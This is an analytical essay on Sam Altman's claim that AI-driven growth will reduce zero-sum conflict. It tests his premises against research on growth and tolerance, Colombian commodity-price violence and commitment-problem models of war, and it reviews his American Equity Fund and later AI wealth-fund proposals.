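# Sam Altman's argument that AI wealth will reduce zero-sum conflict

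## What Altman argues and where he says it

Sam Altman is the chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. According to the biography in OpenAI's *Event Replay* (2026), he was president of the startup accelerator Y Combinator from 2014 to 2019 and co-founded OpenAI in 2015 as a nonprofit research lab. Since 2021 he has argued that AI will make the economy so much larger that people will have less reason to fight over shares of it. He attaches two conditions, that the gains reach most people and that a few companies or governments don't end up holding the power that AI brings.

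In a zero-sum conflict, one side can gain only what another loses. If a town has $10 million to spend each year, giving the schools another million means taking a million from other services, such as roads or police. If the town's revenue grows by 10 percent, the schools can have the extra million without any other budget shrinking. Residents can still quarrel over who gets the new money, and that quarrel is just as zero-sum. But each group can now get more than it did last year without another getting less, and Altman's argument depends on people caring mostly about that.

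### From slow growth to AI

Altman held this view of politics before OpenAI existed. In March 2013, days after automatic federal spending cuts took effect because the two parties could not agree on an alternative, he blamed the deadlock in Washington on slow growth. "Democracy does not work well in a zero-sum world," he wrote in *Growth and Government*. He argued that people notice whether their lives are improving more than how good their lives are, and that they vote for whatever they think will improve things for them. In a growing economy, all of them can get what they voted for. Without growth, one voter can gain only if another loses, so people end up voting against each other.

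Altman cited a graph in which the trendline for US real GDP growth fell from just under 5 percent in 1950 to just under 2 percent in 2013. Over the same decades, he noted, Congress got worse at passing budgets, and it needed 21 stopgap measures for the 2001 budget alone. This is weak evidence, because nearly everything else in the US also changed over those sixty years. The 2001 example counts against his argument, since Congress was haggling over that budget in late 2000, at the end of a long boom.

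*Moore's Law for Everything* (Altman, March 16, 2021) presents AI as the source of the missing growth. The title refers to the observation that for decades computer chips became twice as powerful for the same price about every two years. Altman asks readers to imagine the prices of housing, education, food and clothing halving at the same rate, which would bring them to about a thousandth of their starting level after twenty years. He argues that labor is the main cost at many levels of the supply chain, so once AI can do the work, the price of labor will fall toward zero and the price of goods will follow.

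Altman acknowledges that the price of labor is also somebody's wage. He expects power to shift from people who work to people who own companies and land, and he writes that without new policy most people will end up worse off than they are today. So he says a stable economy needs both growth and "inclusivity", meaning that everyone has a reasonable chance at the resources for the life they want. He then argues that with little or no growth, democracy can turn antagonistic as people try to "vote money away from each other", and distrust and polarization follow. With high growth, "the dogfights can be far fewer", because it is easier for everyone to win.

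Altman's emphasis on inclusivity was new. In 2013 he expected technology to widen the gap between rich and poor, wanted no more than a safety net for the poor, and warned that legislating against the gap would hurt growth. By 2021 he was proposing to tax companies and land every year and pay the proceeds to every adult citizen through an "American Equity Fund."

### The five premises

Altman never numbers his premises. Across the essays he relies on five:

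1. AI makes the economy far larger.
2. People in a fast-growing economy have less reason to take from each other.
3. Growth brings stability only if most people share in the gains.
4. Policy and cheap access to AI can spread the gains.
5. Power must not end up in a few hands.

Premises 1 and 2 alone are not enough to establish his conclusion, because an economy can double in size while most wages fall. In premise 4, he claims that governments and companies can meet the condition in premise 3. He makes no similar claim for premise 5, where he says that power should not concentrate but says much less about what would prevent it.

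The 2021 passage is about voters in a democracy, who move money between groups through taxes and spending. Altman does not mention wars or coups there. Extending the argument to them is a large step, because a general who wants the presidency wants something that growth does not increase. The 2013 post comes closest to discussing such conflicts, in an aside that slow growth probably troubles autocracies less than democracies "right up until the revolution".

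### What the later essays add

Three years later, Altman (2024) did bring up war in *The Intelligence Age*, an essay he posted on September 23, 2024. Its main claim is that deep learning, the method behind current AI, improves predictably with more resources and may lead to superintelligence within a few thousand days. Superintelligence means AI far more capable than people in almost every field. Goldman (2026), reporting for Fortune on an OpenAI policy paper, similarly describes it as AI that can outperform the smartest humans. Developing it takes compute, the computing capacity needed to train and run AI systems. Altman warns that if the world builds too little infrastructure, AI will be a scarce resource "that wars get fought over" and mostly a tool for rich people. The technology writer M.G. Siegler thought this warning was the real substance of the essay and that Altman had buried it.

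The warning rests on different reasoning from the 2021 argument. In 2021 Altman argued that growth would give voters less reason to take each other's income. His 2024 concern was that people would fight over AI itself, which he proposed to prevent by making it abundant. Axios, in *Altman's hazy AI utopia* (2024), read the essay as a promise that prosperity would solve humanity's social and political problems, but noted that Altman acknowledged some trouble with distribution. In September 2025 Altman gave a peaceful version of the same worry in the post *Abundant Intelligence*. He wrote that ten gigawatts of compute might let AI find a cure for cancer or tutor every student on earth, and that if there is not enough for both, someone has to choose.

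*Three Observations*, which Altman posted on February 9, 2025, is about artificial general intelligence (AGI) and focuses more on economics than the other essays do. OpenAI's Charter, its 2018 statement of principles, defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Altman's essay defines it more loosely, as a system that can tackle increasingly complex problems at human level in many fields. He expects the price of many goods to fall dramatically, but says luxury goods and land may become much more expensive. He concedes that technology does not by itself make people more equal, and that the balance of power between capital and labor "could easily get messed up". One remedy he suggests is a compute budget, which would give everyone on Earth an allowance of AI use.

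Altman most often calls the end state abundance, in which intelligence and energy become very cheap, and so do most goods. In *The Gentle Singularity*, posted on June 10, 2025, he dates this to the 2030s and says that with abundant intelligence and energy, plus good governance, people could in theory have anything else. He says developers should first solve the alignment problem, which means making sure that AI systems learn and act toward what people collectively want over the long term. The next step is to make superintelligence cheap, widely available and "not too concentrated with any person, company, or country". He grants that whole classes of jobs will disappear, but argues that a world getting richer this quickly can consider policies it could never afford before. Premise 4 therefore depends on premise 1, because the money to be shared comes from the growth.

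In June 2026, Altman and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, turned most of this into a company plan in *Built for broad benefit* (Altman and Pachocki 2026). The plan is for OpenAI to speed up science, productivity and growth, work to spread the gains widely, and give everyone on Earth a personal AGI. Altman and Pachocki also want power to be spread broadly.

Altman's tone changed later that year. On September 23 he told the United Nations Security Council that AI could be like a new Renaissance or like a new Industrial Revolution of "upheaval and disarray". In *Sam Altman says we need another Renaissance*, Christopher Koopman (2026), who runs the Abundance Institute, objected that Altman had the history backward. He pointed out that an English builder's daily wage bought less food in 1600 than in 1475, whereas the Industrial Revolution began the longest rise in living standards on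 record. Koopman has the stronger argument on living standards. But the exchange raises a problem for premise 2, because Altman now cites the best historical example of the growth he wants as a warning about disorder.

By the autumn he was also saying that the promise of abundance had not persuaded people. In *Why Sam Altman is against a single superintelligence*, an interview with Cheeky Pint (2026), he faulted his own industry for not explaining why AI is worth its possible downsides. He said people hear that things will get cheaper, but also that they will have no job and no control over their future. In December he went further and rejected the idea of trading freedom for material abundance.

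### The evidence that AI will enlarge the economy

Altman supports premise 1 with a price trend and a forecast about robots. In *Three Observations*, he says the cost of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold every twelve months. That compounds to a fall of roughly 32 times over eighteen months, compared with the doubling he gives for Moore's law. His one example is the price per token (the small chunk of text by which AI companies bill), which he says dropped about 150 times from GPT-4 in early 2023 to GPT-4o in mid-2024. That drop is far steeper than his tenfold rate and compares only two products, both from his own company, so the tenfold figure is best read as his estimate.

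Even if the figure is right, it describes the price of yesterday's level of AI. Another of the three observations is that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources behind it. Using logarithms to base ten:

intelligence ≈ log₁₀(resources)

Each extra unit of intelligence then takes ten times the resources. If prices fall tenfold a year, someone on a fixed budget gains about one unit a year. Someone with a thousand times the budget gains at the same rate and stays three units ahead. Altman also claims that the economic value of each further step in intelligence grows faster than exponentially. If so, the three-unit lead is worth a larger multiple every year, and AI could become very cheap for everybody while the gap between what rich and poor users get out of it keeps widening. Altman does not draw this conclusion. He suggests instead that relentlessly driving down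 the cost of intelligence might be enough to spread the benefits. The conclusion follows from his three claims, but the calculation is rough, and the lead would matter less if a modest level of AI covers most of what people need.

Altman expects robots to bring cheap intelligence into the physical economy. In the 2021 essay he imagines solar-powered robots building a house from materials they mine on site, so that the house costs little more than renting the robots. If other robots made those robots, the rent would fall too. The example assumes "land you already own", so it leaves out the cost of land, which robots cannot make. *The Gentle Singularity* describes a larger version, in which people build the first million humanoid robots in the ordinary way. Those robots then mine and refine minerals, drive trucks and run factories to make more robots, which build chip plants and data centers.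 Altman gives no doubling time, but if the number of robots doubled every year, it would grow from a million to about a billion in ten years. As machines take over building data centers, he expects the cost of intelligence to fall close to the cost of electricity. He says the average ChatGPT query uses 0.34 watt-hours, so at ten cents a kilowatt-hour, a dollar would buy the electricity for about 29,000 queries.

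In that essay he thought robots able to do real-world tasks might arrive in 2027, so the loop is still a forecast. He also forecast that systems able to produce novel insights would arrive in 2026. That came true when AI made original discoveries in mathematics that almost nobody had predicted at the start of the year. In March 2026 he said that the thinking capacity inside data centers might exceed human capacity outside them by late 2028 (Fortune, 2026).

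Altman acknowledges that the economy has changed more slowly than AI models have improved. In an August 2026 interview, which 虎嗅网's *Sam Altman最新访谈* (2026) summarizes in Chinese, he recalled expecting in 2023 that GPT-4 would quickly reshuffle the software industry. He admitted that he had underestimated the inertia of companies and people. He still copies and pastes when handling email and keeps his own to-do list, although he has OpenAI's agent Codex to do this for him. The slow adoption matters for his argument about conflict because he reasoned in 2013 that voters respond to how much their lives improve each year, and a very capable technology that spreads slowly may not bring improvements they notice.

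Altman has also tied premise 1 less closely to the growth figures. He said on the a16z podcast of December 6, 2026, which *山姆奥特曼最新访谈* (凤凰网, 2026) translates into Chinese, that he expects AI to push prices down so strongly that GDP might even fall while ordinary people live much better. He also doubts that GDP was ever a good measure. In the same conversation he called for limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence. *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near* (Sanders, 2026) quotes him as a "natural-born tech accelerationist" who found such limits hard to accept but cares more about people staying in control. These limits would probably slow growth too.

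The remark about GDP has some basis, because falling prices can shrink an economy's size in dollars and statisticians have trouble counting things that become free. But real GDP, the measure on Altman's 2013 graph, already corrects for falling prices. If real GDP fell too, he would be claiming a boom that the usual statistics miss. Premise 1 would then need a different test, such as how much a low- or middle-income household can buy from year to year, with rent and land included.

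## Does faster growth make people fight less?

Premise 2 is that if AI passes the household test, and most families can buy more every year, they will have less reason to take from each other. The economist Benjamin Friedman made the best-known case for a claim like this in his 2005 book *The Moral Consequences of Economic Growth*. In *The Moral Case for Growth* (2005), an article drawn from the book, he defines growth as a rising standard of living for "the clear majority of citizens" and argues that such growth more often than not makes a society more tolerant, fair and democratic.

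### Growth and tolerance

Friedman's main example is the United States. From the early 1970s to the early 1990s, the median family's income barely outpaced inflation. Over roughly the same period, he notes, hostility to immigrants grew again, public opposition forced a retreat from affirmative action, and anti-government militias spread. Much of this faded when ordinary people's incomes rose again in the late 1990s.

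In *Economic Growth and the Moral Society*, Friedman says that people judge their lives by relative standards, and he quotes Adam Smith's remark that everyone sooner or later gets used to their permanent situation. Someone who is clearly better off than five years ago feels that they are getting ahead, and so has less need to get ahead of the neighbors. On this account, people are calmed by rising living standards rather than high ones, and Friedman says outright that "merely being rich is no bar" to a society turning intolerant. This complicates Altman's picture of abundance as a state that people reach and then live in, because the calm would wear off once they got used to it, unless living standards kept rising.

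National histories like these are suggestive at best, since so much else changed in the same years. The student uprisings of the 1960s broke out in the US and France during some of the fastest broad growth either country has had. Friedman mentions them to show that such events have many causes, but they also count against his argument. So does his 2005 forecast for China, that wider political freedom "will probably follow" if the economy keeps expanding. Average incomes there have since risen several times over, but in 2018 the legislature abolished the limit on presidential terms. A reviewer of his book, *The Moral Consequences of Economic Growth*, found considerable evidence in it, "not all of it convincing" (Journal of Markets & Morality, 2006).

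*Zero-Sum Thinking and the Roots of US Political Differences* (Chinoy, Nunn and colleagues, 2026) uses far more data, from a survey of about 20,400 US residents between October 2020 and July 2023. Respondents were asked how far they agreed with four statements. One was that if one income class becomes wealthier, this usually comes at the expense of others. The other three were similar claims about ethnic groups, noncitizens and international trade. The researchers combined the answers into an index of zero-sum thinking from 0 to 1.

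Older Americans, who grew up while the incomes of the poorer half were rising quickly, were less zero-sum in their thinking than younger ones. But the economists couldn't separate the effect of growth from that of age using one country, so they turned to the World Values Survey, a long-running international poll. It asks people to place themselves on a ten-point scale between "People can only get rich at the expense of others" and "Wealth can grow so there's enough for everyone." For 91,029 people, they compared the answer with the average growth of GDP per person in the respondent's country during the respondent's first twenty years of life. They controlled for age, gender and birth year, and compared people only with others in the same country and survey wave.

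People who experienced faster economic growth in their youth tended to think in less zero-sum terms. With answers rescaled to run from 0 to 1, each extra percentage point of yearly growth went with a zero-sum score about 0.004 lower (the slope is −0.372, with a standard error of 0.099). The link is statistically clear but very small. If the link held at higher rates, ten extra points of growth every year for twenty years would lower a person's score by about 0.037, or a third of one step on the original ten-point scale.

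A family's own rise seems to matter more. In the US survey, Chinoy and colleagues asked people to place their household's income relative to other families' on a five-step ladder, both now and when they were growing up. Each step up from the parents' position was associated with a score about 0.022 lower on the zero-sum index. The two surveys measure zero-sum thinking differently, so the numbers are only roughly comparable. If people become less zero-sum by climbing past others, AI can't bring that about for everyone, because growth can raise every family's income but not every family's rank. Families that had moved down the ladder were not clearly more zero-sum than those that had stayed put, which is somewhat reassuring for Altman's argument.

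This evidence is about beliefs, and people with zero-sum beliefs don't necessarily fight anyone. They are more likely to support redistribution, affirmative action and tighter limits on immigration. The link with redistribution fits Altman's 2021 claim that growth makes voters less eager to take each other's money. But premises 3 and 4 require voters to back policies that share the gains, and if growth makes people less zero-sum, it may weaken support for the taxes he wants.

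### Coffee, oil and data centers

The most useful evidence on violence comes from Colombia's civil war, in which left-wing guerrillas fought the government and right-wing paramilitaries. Dube and Vargas (2013), in *Commodity Price Shocks and Civil Conflict*, followed more than 950 municipalities from 1988 to 2005. World coffee and oil prices swung for reasons that had little to do with the war, so they could compare changes in violence in places that produced a lot of either commodity with changes elsewhere.

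The price of coffee fell by 68 percent between 1997 and 2003. The fall led to 18 percent more guerrilla attacks, 31 percent more paramilitary attacks, 22 percent more clashes and 14 percent more deaths in the average coffee-growing municipality, relative to places that grew none. With oil, a rise in price increased the violence. The price rose by 137 percent between 1998 and 2005, and paramilitary attacks in the average oil municipality rose by an extra 14 percent.

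Dube and Vargas explain the difference by two opposing effects. Coffee takes many workers, so when its price fell, wages and working hours in coffee areas fell too, and a farm worker gave up less by joining an armed group (the opportunity cost effect). Oil takes few workers, so a higher price does little for wages but leaves more to steal (the rapacity effect). In the 2009 draft of the paper, they report that paramilitaries drilled holes in pipelines and sold the oil on the black market, and that the mayors of six oil towns gave one group control of more than half of the town budgets. Whether a boom brings peace or violence depends on whether wages rise faster than the wealth that armed groups can seize.

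In Colombia, sugar, bananas, palm oil and tobacco followed the same pattern as coffee, while coal and gold followed the same pattern as oil. Similar results appear outside Colombia. *Do Commodity Price Shocks Cause Armed Conflict?* (Blair, Christensen and Rudkin, 2021) pooled 46 natural experiments and found that price changes had no effect on conflict on average, but that higher prices for labor-intensive crops reduced conflict and higher oil prices increased it. Higher prices for minerals that small-scale miners dig and armed groups can easily loot also increased conflict. Small-scale mining employs many people, so it seems that wages don't always prevent conflict when the product is easy to steal.

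A data center is more like an oil well than a coffee farm because it costs billions of dollars to build and employs few people once it is running. If wages also collapse, as Altman expects, the economy would face the equivalent of a coffee crash and an oil boom at the same time.

The comparison is imperfect, because data centers are much harder to loot. A militia that captured one would need electricity, replacement chips, network connections and engineers before it could sell anything. Colombia's armed groups also operated in rural areas where the state was weak. In a rich country with a functioning police force, people are more likely to fight over control of the government that taxes and regulates the data centers, whether through elections, courts or a coup.

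A payment to every citizen would only partly replace wages as a restraint on fighting. Workers who join a militia lose their wages because they can't do both jobs at once, but they would keep receiving the payment unless the state found out they had joined and stopped it. If machines do the fighting, the wages of potential recruits will hardly matter.

### When a bigger pie is worth more to seize

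The talk of bigger pies also hides an assumption about what extra wealth is worth to people who already have plenty. The following numbers are an illustration, not an estimate. Two sides each hold half of a pie of 100, which then grows to 10,000. Either side can seize the other's half by fighting, and the cost of fighting stays fixed. Economists write the value of wealth x to its owner as a utility function u(x), so the gain from seizing the other half is

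u(whole pie) − u(half the pie)

Three common functions give three different answers:

| Utility of wealth x | Gain from seizing when the pie is 100 | Gain from seizing when the pie is 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| ln x | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| −1/x | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| 2√x | 5.9 | 59 |

The units differ between rows, so values can be compared only within a row. With the logarithm, doubling your wealth is worth the same however rich you are, so the temptation to seize the other half doesn't change. When wealth grows a hundredfold, the temptation shrinks to a hundredth with −1/x and grows tenfold with 2√x. If the harm from fighting stays fixed, greater wealth reduces conflict only if the value of extra wealth falls faster than the logarithm implies.

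The value of extra wealth may well fall off that fast for a household that already has a home, food and medical care. But a government that wants military power, or a founder who wants to shape the next century, may value the last billion dollars nearly as much as the first. They are also better placed than the household to start a serious conflict.

But the losses from war may grow with the economy, as they would if war destroyed a constant share of it. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, go further and consider cases in which total wealth becomes enormous only if the rivals cooperate. If it would be 10,000 with cooperation and 100 without, each side would get fifty times as much from an equal split as from winning everything. This is the best version of Altman's argument, and it works with any of the three functions. It requires leaders to know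 that the growth is coming and to believe that fighting would forfeit it. A government that expects to win quickly and keep the growth faces the choice in the table instead.

### Land and rank

Growth also doesn't create more positional goods, whose value comes from having more or better than other people. There is only one presidency, and only a tenth of households can be in the richest tenth. Similarly, if everyone's income rises tenfold, the same families can still outbid the rest for the best coastal land, at a higher price.

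Altman acknowledged in 2021 that the supply of land is fixed, and he named land as one of the two main sources of future wealth. That fits his later warning in *Three Observations* that land may become much more expensive. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) uses the same logic to argue against the Silicon Valley idea of a post-scarcity world. Compute and robots may become cheap compared with resources in limited supply, and people will still have to decide who gets those limited resources.

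Cheap goods could even intensify these contests. When food, clothes and software cost almost nothing, households have more money left to bid for a house in a good location, and people who own no land fall further behind those who do. Robots would ease this by building upward and making remote places pleasant to live in, since people need floor space more than land, but they couldn't add homes with a view of Central Park without blocking the view from others.

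### Rivals who cannot promise restraint

Altman's 2021 argument was about voters, but in conflicts between states the main worry is future power more than present goods. The political scientist James Fearon argued in 1995 that war is puzzling even if governments are selfish, because fighting destroys things and so some peaceful split should leave both sides better off. They may fail to reach that split because of a commitment problem, in which one side cannot credibly promise to keep the deal later. Robert Powell developed the idea for cases in which power is shifting quickly.

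Suppose two sides dispute a prize worth 100. Each has an even chance of winning a war, and war would cost each of them 10, so fighting is worth 50 − 10 = 40 to either. Both know that in five years one side's chance of winning will be 90 percent. Fighting will then be worth 10 − 10 = 0 to the weaker side, so the stronger side can offer it almost nothing. To avoid a war today, the rising side would promise the other 45 and keep 55. But it will have no reason to keep that promise in five years, so the declining side does better by attacking now. If the prize grows to 10,000 and the cost of war stays the same, attacking now is worth 4,990 to the declining side and waiting is worth 990, so the advantage of attacking now rises from 40 to 4,000.

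Growth alone can shift the balance of power. In 1914, some German leaders preferred an early war because they expected Russia, whose economy was growing fast, to be too strong within a few years. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) accepts that AI-driven growth might largely remove scarcity as a source of conflict, but argues that it could still bring war because one state might gain a decisive advantage very quickly. AI is also harder to count than planes or missiles, so both sides could believe that they would win. Fearon doubts that even superintelligence could overcome every countermeasure that protects a nuclear arsenal. He may be right, but the paper points out that even an unjustified fear of a first strike can make states quick to attack.

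One could reply on Altman's behalf that richer parties have more to lose and can afford to compensate each other. MacAskill and Moorhouse say that rising incomes seem to make war less likely. The rising side could also pay in advance, or hand over something it can't easily take back, such as a large stock of AI chips on the other side's territory.

With AI, timing is the difficulty, because most of the wealth lies in the future and a payment made now has to come out of a much smaller economy. The faster the expected growth, the smaller today's economy is relative to the prize. Once the wealth arrives, the stronger side can easily pay the weaker side but no longer has to. Rendall and colleagues mention that AGI might offer a way out by monitoring arms agreements and letting countries make binding commitments. Rivals would need that help early, while the weaker side still had enough power to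 bargain.

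## His proposals for sharing the wealth

The same trouble with promises arises inside a country. If AI makes the owners of companies and land enormously rich while wages fall, the owners could easily afford to pay everyone else, but workers whom nobody needs can't make them do it by threatening to strike. Altman's third and fourth premises, that growth must be shared to bring stability and that policy and cheap AI can share it, concern this problem. The Colombian evidence supports the third, since booms there reduced violence only when they raised wages. The fourth depends on the details, which Altman gave most fully in his earliest proposal.

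### The American Equity Fund

In *Moore's Law for Everything*, Altman offered the American Equity Fund as a "conversation starter". Each year it would work in three steps:

1. Every company above a certain valuation gives the fund shares worth 2.5 percent of its market value.
2. Every private landowner pays the fund 2.5 percent of the land's value, in dollars.
3. The fund pays out the shares and dollars to all citizens over 18, who can use them as they like.

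Altman preferred a tax paid in shares to a tax on profits, because companies can disguise profits, defer them or move them abroad. He also thought that citizens who held shares would want companies to do well. He borrowed his argument for taxing land from Henry George, a political economist of the late 1800s. Land gains value from the businesses, trains and restaurants that other people build around it, so it is fair for the owner to give some of that value back.

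Altman (2021) then estimated the payment ten years on. He put US companies at $50 trillion and private land at $30 trillion, assumed that both would double, and took off 15 percent because the tax itself would push prices down:

($50 trillion + $30 trillion) × 2 × 0.85 × 0.025 = $3.4 trillion a year

That is $13,600 for each of 250 million adults, close to his figure of "about $13,500". Only $5,100 of it would be cash from the land tax, and the other $8,500 would be shares.

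The assumed doubling of company and land values matters most, since without it the payment falls to $6,800. Altman based the growth rate for companies on the past century, but he assumed that land values would rise faster than they have in the past. He also counted all companies, although the tax would not apply to smaller ones.

His timetable also doesn't quite fit his $13,500 estimate. To ease the transition, he wanted the full 2.5 percent tax to apply only once GDP had grown by 50 percent, which he noted had taken 13 years up to 2019. At that pace, the full tax would start three years after the date by which he projected people would receive $13,500. He expected AI to speed up growth, but he also presented the $13,500 as what people would get even if it didn't.

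Altman called the 15 percent drop reasonable without deriving it, and it looks low. Suppose a plot of land earns $5 a year in rent and investors want a 5 percent return, so it sells for $100. Once the owner has to pay 2.5 percent of the price p every year, investors get their 5 percent only if

5 − 0.025p = 0.05p

The price is then about $67, a fall of a third. It would fall by just 15 percent only if investors wanted a return of about 14 percent. If companies and land both lost a third of their value, the yearly payment would be about $10,700. The true fall could be smaller, because investors might accept lower returns if the government taxed both of the main places to put savings. Altman also hoped the new taxes could eventually replace most others, which would push prices back up.

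Even the full $13,600 is only about $1,130 a month, so someone who lost an ordinary wage would be much poorer unless prices fell a long way. Altman expected them to. In a 2022 seminar recorded in GovAI's *Sam Altman and Bill Gale on Taxation Solutions for Advanced AI* (2022), the tax economist William Gale of the Brookings Institution was less sure. He pointed out that a haircut takes about as long as it did 300 years ago, and thought prices might fall more slowly in health care and education, which also involve a lot of human contact, than in computing. Rent could be a bigger problem, since Altman expects land to become more expensive.

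### Who ends up owning the companies

The effect of the 2.5 percent share tax compounds. If the new shares make up 2.5 percent of a company each year, the people who owned it at the start keep a fraction 0.975ⁿ after n years, which is 78 percent after 10 years and slightly less than half after 28. This need not make them poorer. If the company doubles in value over the first decade, their 78 percent is worth about one and a half times what they started with.

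Altman does not say who would vote the new shares. If each citizen voted their own, 250 million people with tiny stakes would rarely outvote a founder with a large block. If the fund voted the shares before distributing them, whoever ran the fund would gain a say in every large company in the country. Companies could also issue non-voting shares, as some technology companies already do.

Altman doesn't say what happens once people sell their shares. He would ban citizens from selling or borrowing against their future payments, so that nobody could trade away a lifetime of income for cash. But the ban doesn't cover shares they have already received. People who need rent money would sell first, mostly to people with savings to invest. After 28 years, the original owners and other wealthy buyers could still hold most of the company, having paid ordinary citizens for it. The plan would still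 share the income, but it would do much less to spread ownership.

### A limit on voting for more

Altman also wanted to stop people from "consistently voting themselves more money", and suggested a constitutional amendment to fix the range within which Congress could set the tax. This is in tension with his second premise, because if growth made people content with their share, they would not need a constitution to stop them from voting for a bigger one. He evidently expected people to keep fighting over shares even in a very fast-growing economy.

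The amendment is still a good idea, because the range it sets could have a floor as well as a ceiling. Owners couldn't easily remove a floor once they no longer needed workers. Alaska's oil dividend shows what can happen without one. The state has paid residents a dividend from its oil fund since 1982, but its constitution protects the fund's principal, not the payment. In 2016 the governor cut the dividend by about half, and politicians have fought over its size ever since. A US amendment needs two-thirds of both houses of Congress and three-quarters of the states, so Americans would have to agree on it early, while people who live on wages still have some bargaining power.

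### Gale's objections

Gale told Altman that he loved "the idea of making everybody an owner". He also agreed that the income tax, which falls increasingly on labor, would be the wrong tool for an economy with shrinking wages. But he said that if the government taxed companies and land, people would avoid the tax by moving their money into bank accounts, gold, art and yachts.

Altman replied that this hardly mattered, because a yacht doesn't compound in value and create a runaway fortune. He wanted to tax people's whole wealth but thought it too hard to administer, whereas a company has a share price that anyone can look up. His answer is decent for yachts but weaker for private companies, which have no daily share price. In the essay, Altman suggested letting private companies with more than $1 billion in revenue build up their tax bill for a limited number of years until they went public.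 OpenAI, which would have been one of them, would owe about $21 billion in shares a year at the $852 billion valuation from its March 2026 funding round, a price that a few investors had negotiated.

Another participant, Robert Long, asked how the tax would reach companies that moved abroad. Altman had proposed a simple test based on the share of revenue a company earns in America. He told Long that companies already report revenue by region, and that he hoped for a single worldwide rate but thought it was probably unrealistic. Gale was less worried than Altman. He said the international side is solvable because the US already taxes foreign companies on their American income.

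A tax on a company's value may create a more serious problem, which Altman himself raised in the essay. The tax gives the company a reason to pay money out to shareholders instead of investing it, and that would slow the growth his plan depends on. The only fix he offered was to keep the tax well below companies' average growth rate.

Gale's alternative, a consumption tax combined with a basic income for everyone, would not require the government to value anything. He had calculated that this combination can be more progressive than the income tax. He acknowledged that it would miss families that save their money to build a dynasty. Those families matter most to Altman's worry about concentrated power, so the consumption tax would be better than his design at fighting poverty but would do less to spread ownership. Altman did not defend his design very hard, telling the seminar that listeners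 should take his technological predictions seriously but that his economic and policy ones were "probably bad".

### From a formula to a list of options

His later ideas have been less specific. When he floated a compute budget in 2025, he didn't say how large it would be or who would supply it. *Sam Altman admits AI is killing the labor-capital balance* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that he told a BlackRock conference in March 2026 that capitalism had depended on some balance of power between labor and capital, and that this changes if it is hard to "outwork a GPU". He said that if there were an easy consensus answer, "we'd have done it by now", and that he didn't think anyone knew what to do. Five years earlier he had published a remedy with a tax rate and a dollar figure, and he apparently no longer thought of it as the answer, though he may have meant only that people disagree about the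 remedy.

A few weeks later, OpenAI released *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), a 13-page policy paper that describes its ideas as "early and exploratory". One is a Public Wealth Fund that would give every citizen a stake in AI-driven growth. The fund would invest in AI companies and in the wider set of firms that adopt AI, and it could pay the returns directly to citizens. OpenAI says only that policymakers and AI companies should work out together how to "seed" it. Gardels, who supports the proposal in *OpenAI Proposes A 'Social Contract' For The Intelligence Age*, suggests the 2.5 percent share tax from 2021 as the source of the money. A critic at Tech Policy Press complains of "vague mechanisms", which is a fair criticism of the financing.

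OpenAI does suggest taxes elsewhere in the paper. Its list, quoted in Fortune (2026), includes higher taxes on capital gains at the top, on corporate income and on sustained returns from AI. In 2021 Altman had rejected taxing profits because companies hide them so easily, and OpenAI doesn't seem to have explained the change. Two months after the paper, in its public policy agenda, OpenAI (2026) committed itself only to working on an economic plan that "contemplates" tax modernization and public wealth funds. The agenda also encourages "industry-neutral" tax rules for data centers, which would be hard to reconcile with a special tax on AI returns.

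Altman made the one proposal with a specific figure in the summer. He suggested that every leading American AI developer put 5 percent of its equity into a fund modeled on the Alaska Permanent Fund, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI mulling giving US gov't a 5% stake in the company*, which summarizes a Financial Times report. OpenAI's share would be worth about $42.6 billion, roughly what it would owe over two years under the share tax he proposed in 2021. None of the other companies had said it would join.

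Senator Bernie Sanders had just introduced a bill that would require the largest AI companies to hand over half their stock in a one-time transfer, according to his office's press release, *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*. A commission of seven, nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate, would vote the shares and could block decisions it thought harmful to the public. The bill therefore settles who would vote the shares, which Altman left open in 2021, although a president with a friendly Senate would have a lot of influence over those votes. Munis (2026) reports in *‘Make AI work for ordinary people’* that Altman met Sanders that June and agreed that the public should have equity in AI companies, but said he couldn't support a 50 percent stake. Altman's own share tax would have passed a total of 50 percent in its twenty-eighth year,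 though it would have given the owners decades of growth first and distributed the stock among citizens.

Sanders's office estimates that his fund would hold $7 trillion and that a 5 percent dividend would pay everyone in America more than $1,000 a year. By the same arithmetic, the 5 percent stake Altman proposes would pay about $100. That is less than a hundredth of the sum he had in mind in 2021, mainly because the American Equity Fund would have taxed land and every large company each year. Even $100 is optimistic for now. Munis notes that OpenAI and Anthropic were not profitable, so a fund holding their stock would have to sell some of it to pay anyone. The stake could pay much more if these companies come to dominate the economy, as Altman expects, but until then the payments would be too small to change how a family feels about its prospects. According to Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump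 administration as its latest investor* (2026), some investors interviewed thought the proposal read like a publicity stunt.

Congress had enacted none of these plans by August 2026. Axios reported in July that a deal with the AI companies would probably need a new law, and Munis thought the Sanders bill unlikely to pass. The closest existing program is the Trump Accounts, investment accounts for children that Congress created in 2025. Some officials wanted to put AI shares into them. On August 17 OpenAI's *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age* (2026) announced grants to 14 independent projects that would test and challenge the ideas in the April paper.

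### Income, shares or compute

The proposals differ in what people would receive, and Altman's best argument is for shares. He said at the seminar that someone given $3,000 will resent Jeff Bezos for getting richer when Amazon's stock rises 25 percent, but someone given one share of Amazon will be pleased. If he is right, shares reduce the envy that economic growth doesn't, because people gain when richer people gain. Gale thought the choice between shares and cash would matter little in the short run, but he expected people to be more likely to save shares, so many more families might build up some wealth over ten or twenty years.

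Shares are risky for people who depend on them. If the market falls by a third, so does the share part of the payment, in what may already be a bad year for jobs. Such drops could produce the anger Altman wants to prevent. A fixed cash payment is steadier and can be spent directly on rent, but it is politically vulnerable because legislators have to find the money again every year, as they do in Alaska.

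At the seminar, the economist Daniel Susskind argued that people feel solidarity partly because they see each other contributing, and that a payment to everyone could undermine that. His worry applies to both cash and shares. Gale answered that studies of basic income find only a modest drop in how much people work. That doesn't fully answer Susskind, who was asking about a world in which the work has gone. Altman agreed with Susskind and said that basic income was only half the solution. He hoped that people would find meaning in making art and in helping to decide what values AI should have.

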